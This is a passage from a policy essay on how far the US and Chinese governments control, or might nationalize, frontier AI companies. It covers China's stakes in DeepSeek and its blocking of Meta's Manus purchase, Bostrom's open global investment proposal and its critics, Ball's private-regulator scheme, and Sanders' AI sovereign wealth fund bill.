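- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has combined frontier models with its military systems.

The stages are useful for sorting the controls, but they may not show the order in which governments adopt them. In June 2026 the government was still asking for voluntary early access to models (the first stage), but it also restricted two models (the second) and reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks (the third). Governments seem to adopt whichever control addresses the latest problem and fill in the earlier steps afterwards.

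The four triggers explain when pressure on the companies will rise, but not when control will turn into ownership, because the same events could lead to either. Government control could also grow a great deal without any outside shock. Integrating frontier models into military work makes the armed forces depend on them, and that dependence is a reason to demand more control.

But each time Washington restricts an American model, foreign customers have more reason to choose Chinese models with published weights, which nobody in Washington can turn off. If enough customers switch, American officials will control a smaller share of the AI that the world uses.

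### China

China's government already has more control over the country's AI companies than Washington has over American ones, mostly without owning them. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models with the country's internet regulator. Large companies usually have a Communist Party committee, through which officials can exert influence without relying on a contract or statute. The state is also a large customer, directly and through the companies it owns.

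The Chinese state is also becoming a major supplier of compute. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that oversees China's biggest state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in computing power, and the current five-year plan covers leasing compute, evaluating models and monitoring computing capacity nationally. AI developers badly need this computing power. DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, refused outside investment for years and changed its mind partly to pay for computing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. A state that allocates scarce chips can reward cooperative companies without passing a law or buying shares in them.

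When DeepSeek raised money in June 2026, the state bought a few shares as well. Private investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that only a state-backed AI investment fund invested in the company directly and received voting rights. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* adds that the fund can also sell early, but notes that Reuters, which also reported the round, could not independently verify the details.

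The company registry later showed that the fund held only about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). That stake is worth around $145 million at the price implied by another investor's filing. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of his own money, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes the round as strengthening his control.

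A shareholder with 0.28% of the votes has too few to outvote the others, but a direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company has a legal right to inspect its minutes and accounts. The private investors in Liang's partnership do not have that right. Small stakes can also carry more influence than their size suggests. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board. The state's financial involvement in DeepSeek has also grown. The company's second funding round, in October, raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), with many state-backed investors taking part, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* counts some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among them.

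The clearest recent case of Chinese control concerns Manus, a startup whose AI agent carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its founders started the company in China, moved it to Singapore in 2025, and sold it to Meta that December for $2 billion. Beijing opened an investigation in January. In March the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country (Liu 2026, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it. Its one-line statement did not name Meta (Michigan Public 2026).

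The legal publisher Chambers points out that, on paper, this was a sale by a Singapore company to an American one. Beijing relied on a security review that covers indirect as well as direct foreign investment in China. Morgan Lewis' legal analysis *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of that review to undo a cross-border AI deal. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that Meta had already connected Manus to its internal systems and said that the purchase was lawful, but by August was preparing to unwind the deal completely. Manus went back to being an independent company, and Beijing, having blocked Meta's ownership, showed no interest in owning it.

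Other interventions are even less well documented. In April, officials reportedly told several AI companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. According to Quartz (2026), the startups Moonshot AI and StepFun received this instruction, and ByteDance was told it needed permission before any sale of existing shares to American investors. This is weaker evidence than the Manus order because it all comes from one Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, which Reuters could not immediately verify (*China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*). If the report is accurate, Beijing changed who may invest in its leading developers without publishing a rule. According to the law firm Withers, the securities regulator is also steering companies towards listing as mainland companies rather than through offshore entities, which makes a repeat of Manus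 harder.

With all these tools, Beijing has little to gain from seizing a developer and could lose a lot. The Cairo Review points out that the state can compel a company to cooperate but not to be at the frontier. Chinese developers rely on ambitious engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment, and a nationalized developer could lose its best people and fall behind however many chips it received. Even control without ownership could drive talent away. Before the Manus decision, analysts warned that undoing the sale might encourage Chinese founders to start their companies abroad from the beginning.

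The Cairo Review argues that Beijing might still take harder measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a model caused a serious security or political incident. Other possible triggers are a war or crisis over Taiwan, evidence that American companies had crossed a dangerous threshold while China depended on private firms with other priorities, and a discovery that Chinese developers were relying on foreign computing or capital beyond Beijing's reach. The Manus and investment cases suggest that officials already worry about this reliance. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licences, more party involvement, compulsory government access and rationed compute. It would turn to formal expropriation only if those failed.

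China's case also suggests that state control does not necessarily lead to military integration. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while American agencies use American models in cyber operations. By that measure, the United States has drawn its developers further into military work than China has, even though it has fewer formal powers over them.

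### Who is responsible?

The main objection to control without ownership is that nobody is clearly responsible for it. Nationalizing a company is a public act that normally requires a law and compensation, and afterwards a minister or agency is responsible for what the company does. Controls, by contrast, can accumulate through export orders, purchasing decisions and phone calls. If the government clears a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, the company and the government can each blame the other.

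Something like this happened with Fable 5. According to The Cairo Review, a cloud provider, the developer, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision together. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a way around the model's safeguards but had given no details. The June executive order made early government access to new models voluntary, but several executives reportedly believe officials expect it anyway. If companies are afraid to decline, a voluntary scheme works much like a licence, except that Congress never voted for it and there is no procedure for appeal.

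Government shareholdings can make responsibility less clear. Washington now holds stakes in 40 companies, and Klaassen (2026) describes these stakes as bids for control with no exit strategy in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. Kalash favours small public stakes in AI but warns about a government being a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. It would lose money whenever it blocked a profitable release. He would put the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and keep the fund's managers out of regulatory decisions.

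Defenders of soft nationalization can reply that ownership wouldn't solve the problem. A state-owned developer could be more secretive than a private one, and it would have no independent owner to object. When the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, which shut it out of government contracts, Anthropic challenged the decision in court, as Grogan notes, which a division of the Pentagon could not have done. Controls are also easier to reverse. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after imposing them, whereas selling a nationalized company back to investors can take years. A legislature can also write controls into law that name the official who decides and set a standard of evidence, a deadline and a right of appeal. Defence contractors already work under published rules of roughly this kind.

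This is a good reply to anyone who would prefer full state ownership. It is less convincing about how control is growing in practice, because Congress could pass such a law but has not, and every crisis that officials manage without one makes it seem less necessary. The objection also does not weaken the forecast. If a government can gain control over AI companies without a vote, a budget or a statute, control will be much easier to get than ownership, which makes soft nationalization more likely whether or not it is a good idea.

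## The view that private firms should build it under public rules

Whether governments will take control of AI is a separate question from whether they should. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies should build AGI and that people and governments anywhere in the world should be able to buy their shares. Each company's home country would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Bostrom calls this model open global investment (OGI).

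Bostrom describes OGI as something the status quo imperfectly approximates. He says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction and developed it so that people could compare it with more radical ideas, such as a Manhattan Project or an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite consortium Intelsat. He intends it for the years before full superintelligence and takes no position on whether anyone should build AGI.

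### How it would work

Bostrom's fullest example is an imaginary American company called AGI Corp. It is listed on a stock exchange, and private investors, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds around the world buy its shares. Foreign governments, including rival ones, can also buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

The company issues several classes of share, which all earn the same profit but carry different numbers of votes. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone can buy Class A, but the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to the founders. That restriction would give governments a reason to accept the framework. The unequal votes also let the holders of a few shares outvote everyone else. If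 1% of the shares were Class C and 99% were Class A, the Class C holders would have 91% of the votes and 1% of the profits.

The US government sets the safety rules. It can block products it considers unsafe, stop work on more advanced models until AGI Corp meets certain standards, and vet technical staff. In return, it gives up some of its other powers. It could promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreign shareholders sell.

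If there is only one such company, the government also helps it get ahead, for example by subsidising it, making it harder for competitors to get chips, and letting it buy those competitors without antitrust trouble. If there are several, the government doesn't do this, and the result looks much more like the present. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

Since he wrote, it has become easier for the public to own shares in AI companies, which is half of his proposal. In mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, and only large investors could hope to buy into them directly. Now anyone with a brokerage account can own part of Anthropic, or of xAI through SpaceX. The other half, the promise to leave the companies alone, looks weaker. OGI allows a government to restrict a dangerous model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, but declaring a company a supply-chain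 risk after a dispute over military uses fits OGI much less well.

### Why wide ownership might prevent a takeover

Defence contractors have mostly stayed independent despite the government's power over them. According to Bostrom, they have done so by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in the districts of important politicians. AI companies could try the same things, but he thinks they would be more vulnerable and will need other sources of political support, because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people for their size, and voters may blame them for job losses.

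Under OGI, AGI Corp would try to gain those friends by selling them shares. Expropriation, the state's taking of property with or without full compensation, would cost shareholders money, so rich and politically influential Americans who owned part of AGI Corp would have a personal reason to oppose it. They would also have a reason to defend property rights in general, because the rest of their wealth depends on those rights. If foreign governments owned shares, a seizure would also become a diplomatic dispute. Bostrom compares this to multinational companies bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts.

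Rival countries that expect a share of the profits might also be less desperate to build AGI first, or to sabotage whoever does. Bostrom admits that shares wouldn't currently be enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, but thinks they might make those projects a little less urgent.

He suggests several other ways to make a seizure harder:

- Political leaders could promise not to nationalize the company, and repeat the promise regularly. Ideally they would put it into laws and treaties.
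- Overseas holding companies could own some of the intellectual property. Oil and mining companies use similar structures to protect themselves from unstable governments.
- The company could keep some data centres and copies of its model weights abroad, so that a government that seized everything at home would still not have all of it.
- Foreign governments could hold keys without which the American data centres would stop working.

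In the last idea, each participating country uses a cryptographic key to sign a message that it sends to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, no single country could stop AGI Corp, but any six could by withholding their messages.

Congress seems unlikely to agree to this. Keeping weights abroad is more plausible, but every additional site is another place where a spy could steal them. Both measures also make the company harder to regulate. A government has to be able to stop a dangerous model immediately, which is difficult if the company keeps the weights where the government can't seize them.

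As long as private firms build advanced AI under public rules, a powerful new model can be used only if the company chooses to build and release it and the government allows it. Bostrom calls this a dual veto, and thinks it would make an extreme concentration of power less likely. A state-run project would need only the government's agreement.

Anthropic and the US government each used a veto of this kind in 2026. But a veto is useful only to someone who can bear the consequences of using it, and a company that depended on military contracts might have given in to the Pentagon. If there are several developers, one company's refusal may achieve little, because the government can ask another. Bostrom sees this as a reason to have only one company or a few. A veto over releases also does nothing about models that a company uses only internally, unless officials know about them.

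Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI started improving very quickly. He argues that military commanders need discretion to react to events, and that AGI may require the same. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, a permanent oversight board or even a public-private partnership. These arrangements might let oversight keep pace, but the closer the company and the government get, the less likely either is to veto what the other wants, and at some point OGI becomes a form of soft nationalization with a wider group of shareholders.

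### The inequality comparison

Bostrom argues that OGI would be more equal than nationalization of AGI by the US government. Only about 4.2% of the world's population lives in the United States, so the other 95.8% would own none of a nationalized AGI. He measures the difference with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

To calculate the Gini coefficient, we rank everyone from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that belongs to the people up to each point. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

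Suppose the US government owns AGI Corp and every American has an equal stake. The Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of humanity, who have no stake, and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it, *B*, is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, or about 0.96.

Nobody has measured the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 by starting from the figure for all wealth, about 0.89, and adjusting it upwards because shares are more concentrated. (The richest 1% of Americans own about 35% of the country's wealth but 54% of its publicly traded shares.) A coefficient of 0.91 is what we would get if 9% of humanity owned AGI Corp in equal parts, compared with 4% for a coefficient of 0.96. Nine percent of humanity is more than twice the population of the United States. Taxes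 on the company and its shareholders would spread the money further, and competition between several companies would pass some of it to customers.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that AGI Corp's shareholders would resemble the owners of shares in general. Investors tend to prefer companies in their own country. If Americans ended up with all the shares, distributed about as unequally as the shares they own now, OGI would be less equal than nationalization, because unequal holdings among the same 4.2% of people raise the coefficient.

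The result also depends on counting all of humanity. If only Americans are counted, an equal stake for every citizen has a Gini coefficient of 0, and no company that sells its shares could come close to that. Bostrom is right that foreigners matter morally just as much, but American politicians answer to American voters, and a poor American would probably gain more from an equal public stake than from the right to buy shares.

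A more serious problem is that Bostrom uses the figure of 0.90 to 0.92, which describes who gets the profits, to describe influence as well. His own share classes separate the two. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta who buys a Class A share in Anthropic gets some of the profits and a vote that can't outweigh the founders'. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but OGI doesn't require it.

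Even with ordinary shares, someone other than the investor often casts the vote. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage investments for millions of people, control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, but this is generous to the fund managers, because people usually choose a fund for its fees and returns rather than for how it will vote.

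Foreign shareholders would also have no vote on the US government's decisions, and the government could still forbid a release. So whatever shares they owned, the 95.8% of humanity outside the US would have no say in the government's veto and perhaps a small say in the firm's.

This matters more as AGI becomes more valuable. Bostrom considers the possibility that AGI will make the world so rich that almost any share would be enough. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everybody alive could have about 10 solar systems. He doesn't rely on this, partly because people also care about having more than others. The problem is even clearer with influence over the future, because one person can have more of it only if someone else has less. If the profits are astronomical, how equally we divide them will matter much less than who makes the decisions.

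### The case against government control

OGI gives the government a fairly large role, much larger than the one in Adam Thierer's case for private AI, which he made for the R Street Institute in June 2026. Thierer opposes smaller government stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" for the same reasons he opposes state ownership.

Thierer's main argument is that innovation depends on many companies trying different ideas, because nobody knows in advance which will work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and Thierer expects it to protect the existing ones. He thinks this would also weaken the United States against China, because private competition put American technology ahead.

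He also expects cronyism, because if officials can decide whether a company succeeds or fails, its managers will put their effort into pleasing them. His best support comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to identify the public interest with the interest of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the board could not be fixed and helped abolish it.

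Thierer's last worry is about speech. People get information from AI models, so a government with influence over an AI company could change what millions of people read. He points out that the Trump administration has used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. An administration with a similar stake in an AI company could pressure the company over politics instead.

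Some of these examples, however, don't involve government ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated private airlines. Thierer's main example of officials threatening the media is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened to revoke private broadcasters' licences. If these cases show that government control leads to favouritism and censorship, they count against licensing AI companies as well as nationalizing them.

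Thierer would probably agree, since he lists licensing among the things that would slow innovation. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. But he doesn't explain how such rules would stop a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a bioweapon. A general law against murder punishes the person who uses the weapon only after the attack, when thousands of people may already be dead.

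*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) makes a narrower argument by dividing the industry into layers. Khanna sees almost no case for state ownership in the bottom layer, where thousands of small companies build applications. Data centres and chips raise questions about supply. Only frontier models could cause the kind of catastrophe that might justify treating AI like nuclear technology. Even there, he thinks a state-owned developer would probably be slower and less capable, and he wants the state to regulate private developers instead.

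Whether slower development is worse depends on the danger. People who worry that companies are about to lose control of their models would welcome a delay, so the argument that a government takeover would slow innovation is unlikely to persuade those who most want the government to step in.

Khanna writes from Singapore, which has never tried to build a frontier model. Most countries haven't either, and couldn't nationalize a frontier developer. Their choice is between a foreign company and a foreign government project, and they can buy shares only in the company. That is a good reason for them to prefer OGI, even if they get few votes.

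### Private regulators

Dean Ball's proposal tries to get safety rules without giving officials much discretion. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private organisations should write the standards and check that developers follow them, while a public commission supervises the organisations. It would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private regulators. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is technically competent and independent of the industry.
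2. A developer can choose one of these regulators, meet its standards and accept an audit every year. It can also stay out of the scheme.
3. If a customer misuses a certified developer's model and hurts someone, the victim can't sue the developer for damages. This protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model that escapes during testing.
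4. The regulator can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw the regulator's licence.

Developers have a reason to join because American courts might otherwise hold them responsible for what their customers do. Ball thinks this would be a bad way to govern AI because judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first rules, based on whichever cases reached them. He points out that nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used the phone, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as phone service.

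Several regulators could specialise and experiment, for example by using AI to test other AI systems, but developers might all choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a regulator loses its licence, every developer it certified loses protection from lawsuits. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

This is clever, but the penalty may be too large to use. If the commission withdrew the licence of a regulator that had certified most of the leading developers, it would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so it would be under great pressure not to. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before 2008, the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that failed.

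Ball's scheme also gives nobody release authority. A developer that isn't afraid of lawsuits can stay out of the scheme and release whatever it likes. Lawsuits deter developers least in the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it has. The scheme could do a lot to reduce ordinary fraud and hacking, but it would do less about the emergencies that make governments consider taking over, so it probably wouldn't prevent a takeover.

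### Objections to open global investment

Bostrom's paper attracted a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts the criticisms into three groups: that OGI won't work, that it won't do enough, and that it will have bad side effects.

The first criticism is that OGI needs property rights that many governments, including China's, don't reliably respect. Some readers doubted that even the United States could keep its promises. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely OGI is, but not how desirable it is. He adds that investors still lend to the US government for 30 years at rates that aren't high by historical standards, so they seem to trust its financial commitments.

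The bond market is weak evidence that a government would keep this promise. The United States repays its lenders partly because it will want to borrow again, whereas it would need to seize a superintelligence only once. OGI would do the most good if the United States and China owned parts of each other's developers, but both governments are trying to limit such ownership. Beijing has reportedly curbed American investment in its AI companies, and a US government committee can block foreign investors from buying significant stakes in American ones.

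One objection to OGI is that it barely changes the status quo and doesn't stop AI from escaping human control, criminals from misusing it or a company from using it to seize power. Bostrom answers that governments can add whatever safety rules they like, and that the company and the government could each stop a dangerous model. He accepts that people who want to halt AI development altogether should support a different proposal. This is a fair answer, but it makes safety depend on rules whose details he leaves to others.

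Wide ownership could make good rules harder to pass. People whose savings depend on AGI Corp have a reason to oppose its nationalization, and the same reason to oppose a law that delays its next model by a year. OGI needs shareholders who can stop the government from taking the company but can't stop it from regulating the company, and there is no obvious way to arrange that.

OGI would have the bad side effect of rewarding people for doing something dangerous. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who made this criticism, says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he thought starting another AI company would increase the risk of extinction. Anthropic is now worth more than a thousand times as much, and Dai objects that OGI would protect the fortunes of those who invested.

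Bostrom replies that our economy doesn't generally pay people according to whether they increase or reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules. He would rather adjust how much we praise them. He would also accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%, which would amount to expropriation. This answer is reasonable for people who have already invested but less satisfying for those who haven't yet, because a promise to protect the profits of AGI encourages more people to build it.

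### Can a government promise not to take over?

Before AGI exists, a government that wants private investors to pay for it has good reason to promise to leave them alone. Once it exists, the investors have already spent their money and the government might gain a great deal by breaking its promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Investors can foresee this, so they will believe the promise only if the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

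Bostrom's proposals all try to increase the harm a government would do itself by seizing an AGI company, but successfully building AGI would give the government more to gain from seizure and might also reduce that harm. Governments usually respect property partly because they want people to keep investing. If officials thought a superintelligence would provide all the wealth and military power they could want, a bad reputation with investors wouldn't worry them much. A promise not to seize the company is therefore least reliable when AGI is most powerful, which is when investors and foreign governments would most need it.

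Bostrom's best response is that other promises are even less reliable. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that the two countries would continue to cooperate fully after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Formal treaties are somewhat stronger, but if Congress later passes a law that overrides one, American courts will follow the law. Property has better protection, because the Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes it. Foreign shareholders can also sue in American courts.

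He is probably right about this, at least for investors who mainly want their money back. But the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property if it pays compensation, and the payment can come very late. The US military seized the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux should receive about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land.

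A foreign government that bought shares to influence how AGI was built would have a similar complaint, since compensation would not restore that influence. It would also have less legal protection than other shareholders, because the United States can freeze foreign assets during a national security crisis. The Chinese government would therefore have less reason than any other shareholder to trust the arrangement, even though its trust would do the most to slow a race.

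Compensation also weakens the argument that shareholders will prevent a takeover. Investors will fight a government that wants to take their shares for nothing, but many will happily sell for 20% more than the market price. They have even less to object to if the government leaves their shares alone and takes over decisions about training and release, as long as the company keeps making money. Wide ownership is a good defence against confiscation but a much weaker one against a purchase or soft nationalization, which are more likely in the United States.

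A government's ability to run a company may matter more than its promises. *Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp 2012) models investment in countries where courts offer little protection. In the model, a company that is technologically ahead of the government has something like a property right, because the government would lose much of the company's value by taking it. Industries where companies have a smaller advantage are at risk first. The United States has much better courts than the countries Opp had in mind, but his reasoning would apply in an emergency severe enough for officials to ignore the courts.

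By this reasoning, AI companies are fairly safe from takeover as long as the US government needs their staff to build the next frontier model, but much less so once models can design their own successors.

Bostrom accepts that no legal framework could survive enough political pressure, and notes that Americans could even amend the Constitution to let the government seize a company. The devices he proposes could still make a seizure slow, expensive and public. That would probably be enough to protect a company from an angry president or a populist campaign, but probably not from a government that believed whoever controlled the company would control the world.

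## The view that the public should own it

Bostrom would let anyone in the world buy shares in an AGI company, but most people have little or no money to buy them. Some politicians and writers want the public to own part or all of the leading AI companies without paying for the shares. Some want citizens to share in the profits, some want citizens to have votes, and a few want a public agency to run the service. Campaigners often argue for several of these at once, but a government could do any one of them alone. The reasons for sharing the profits give little support to letting officials decide when to release a model.

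### A share of the profits

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argues that companies built AI out of the public's books, songs, computer code and conversations, so the public should share in the wealth it generates. One of his models is Alaska, which put oil revenue into a state fund and has paid residents a dividend for decades, including $1,000 each in 2025.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that "influence does not create ownership". Novelists learn from earlier novelists without owing any government a share of their royalties. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also notes that Alaska and Norway filled their funds with revenue from resources they already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). These are good objections to the argument from training data, which has another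 problem. If AI comes from the writing of all humanity, people in other countries should get a share of the dividend as well as Americans.

A better argument for sharing the profits, regardless of who wrote the training data, is that a public stake in AI companies would work as insurance, paying the most if workers lost the most. If AI does much of the work that people do now, money that goes to workers will go to the owners of AI companies. Governments that rely on taxing wages will then lose revenue just as more people need help. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, has given a similar warning about countries with no place in the AI supply chain, according to a Reuters column.

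A tax could provide the same insurance. Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend", which would use taxes on the AI sector to pay Americans. Shares gain value when investors expect profits, which may be years before there are any profits to tax. But a tax raises money the government can spend immediately, and it doesn't make the government an owner.

OpenAI has proposed giving the public a share of AI profits through stock ownership. In April 2026 it suggested a "public wealth fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI, under a plan in which the other leading developers would also give up 5%. OpenAI's stake was then worth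 about $42.6 billion (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). Khaleej Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026) adds that the shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, but that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5% of its value every year would give each person about $9. Even if OpenAI became ten times more valuable, the payment would be about $92 a year, which wouldn't replace much of anyone's wages.

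### Half the shares and half the votes

Sanders wants the public to have power as well as money. AI executives are taking risks with other people's jobs and safety, and he thinks the people who bear those risks should be able to slow the technology down. Putting public representatives on a company's board could allow this where ordinary regulation might not, because directors can find out what the company plans to train before it starts. A regulator may hear about a model only when the company is ready to sell it.

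The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock. It covers any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company that also does other business, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business within 90 days.

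The companies would pay with new shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%. The government would also get half of every class of share, regardless of what the company's charter allowed.

The tax would recur, despite what its name suggests. Whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would have to give the government the same number for free. Suppose OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, wanted to raise $100 billion. The new investors would get about 7.4% of the company. Normally every existing shareholder's stake would shrink by 7.4%. Under the bill the government's half can't shrink, so the private shareholders would have to give up all 7.4 points from their 50, or nearly 15% of what they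 own. Frontier developers constantly raise money to pay for compute, so this could slow them down more than anything the government did with its votes.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members, with Senate confirmation, from lists that congressional leaders supply, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court has weakened similar protections at other agencies. The commission would choose directors for each company. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost shareholders money, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

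*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5% annual payout would provide more than $1,000 for every American. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, which does come to more than $1,000 per person. But a $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion, about five times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the money would have to come from companies like Nvidia, which was worth roughly $5 trillion in June and would have contributed half of that, or $2.5 trillion.

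It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the fund would have to rely mainly on dividends. Private shareholders would hold the same classes of share and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. Companies that are borrowing and selling shares to build data centres are unlikely to pay out that much soon.

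The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, and President Trump could veto a new version.

### Who could stop a release?

The table shows what stakes of different sizes would be worth at the two companies' November valuations. The annual payment is based on a hypothetical fund that holds the same stake in both companies and pays out 5% of its value each year.

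| Public stake | Value in OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) | Value in Anthropic ($1.5 trillion) | Annual payment per American | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $62.5 billion | $75 billion | about $20 | None |
| 10% | $125 billion | $150 billion | about $40 | None |
| 50% of every class | $625 billion | $750 billion | about $200 | Could block many board decisions, but has no automatic veto over releases |

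A government that owned 5% or 10% of Anthropic or OpenAI could make money from its stake but would not control the company. Its ordinary shares in Anthropic would let it vote, but the founders could always outvote it. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation would still choose the board.

Giving the government half of every class of shares would be very different, because Anthropic would have to issue it new shares in the classes that control the company. The government would presumably share the founders' majority of the general vote, and it would have half the votes of the trust's class, which elects most of the board. The government and the trust could then block each other's candidates. But boards usually leave decisions about releasing a model to managers, and shareholders don't vote on them. If the board split evenly, the government's directors could stop it from adopting a new policy, but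 they couldn't make it adopt a rule against releasing dangerous models or dismiss a chief executive who released one.

The same 50% could be much more powerful in a company with many small shareholders. Some of them never vote, so a commission that always cast half of the possible votes could probably elect every director. Sanders promised "equal representation" in his op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill goes further and requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which might mean all of them at Nvidia.

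Founders who expected the tax could avoid this by moving their own powers into a contract before it applied. The bill would give the commission the powers that come with shares, but a company can also give particular investors powers by contract. According to Americans for Financial Reform, Delaware changed its law so that large early investors can hold special rights that effectively let them control a board.

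*First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the platform of Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, proposes taking control more directly by having the public elect or appoint one more than half of the directors at every frontier developer. This majority could forbid releases without its approval and dismiss executives who disobeyed. The platform also supports public ownership, but the board majority wouldn't depend on it. A single golden share could also give the government a veto over releases. Acquiring half the stock is an expensive and unreliable way to get the votes to stop dangerous releases.

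Sanders's commission would also have trouble slowing the whole industry down. To prevent the government from running a cartel, the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when every public director has the same goals. But if the rule were enforced, the commission might not be able to make the leading developers pause together, which is the kind of pause developers would find easiest to accept.

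### Washington's own shares

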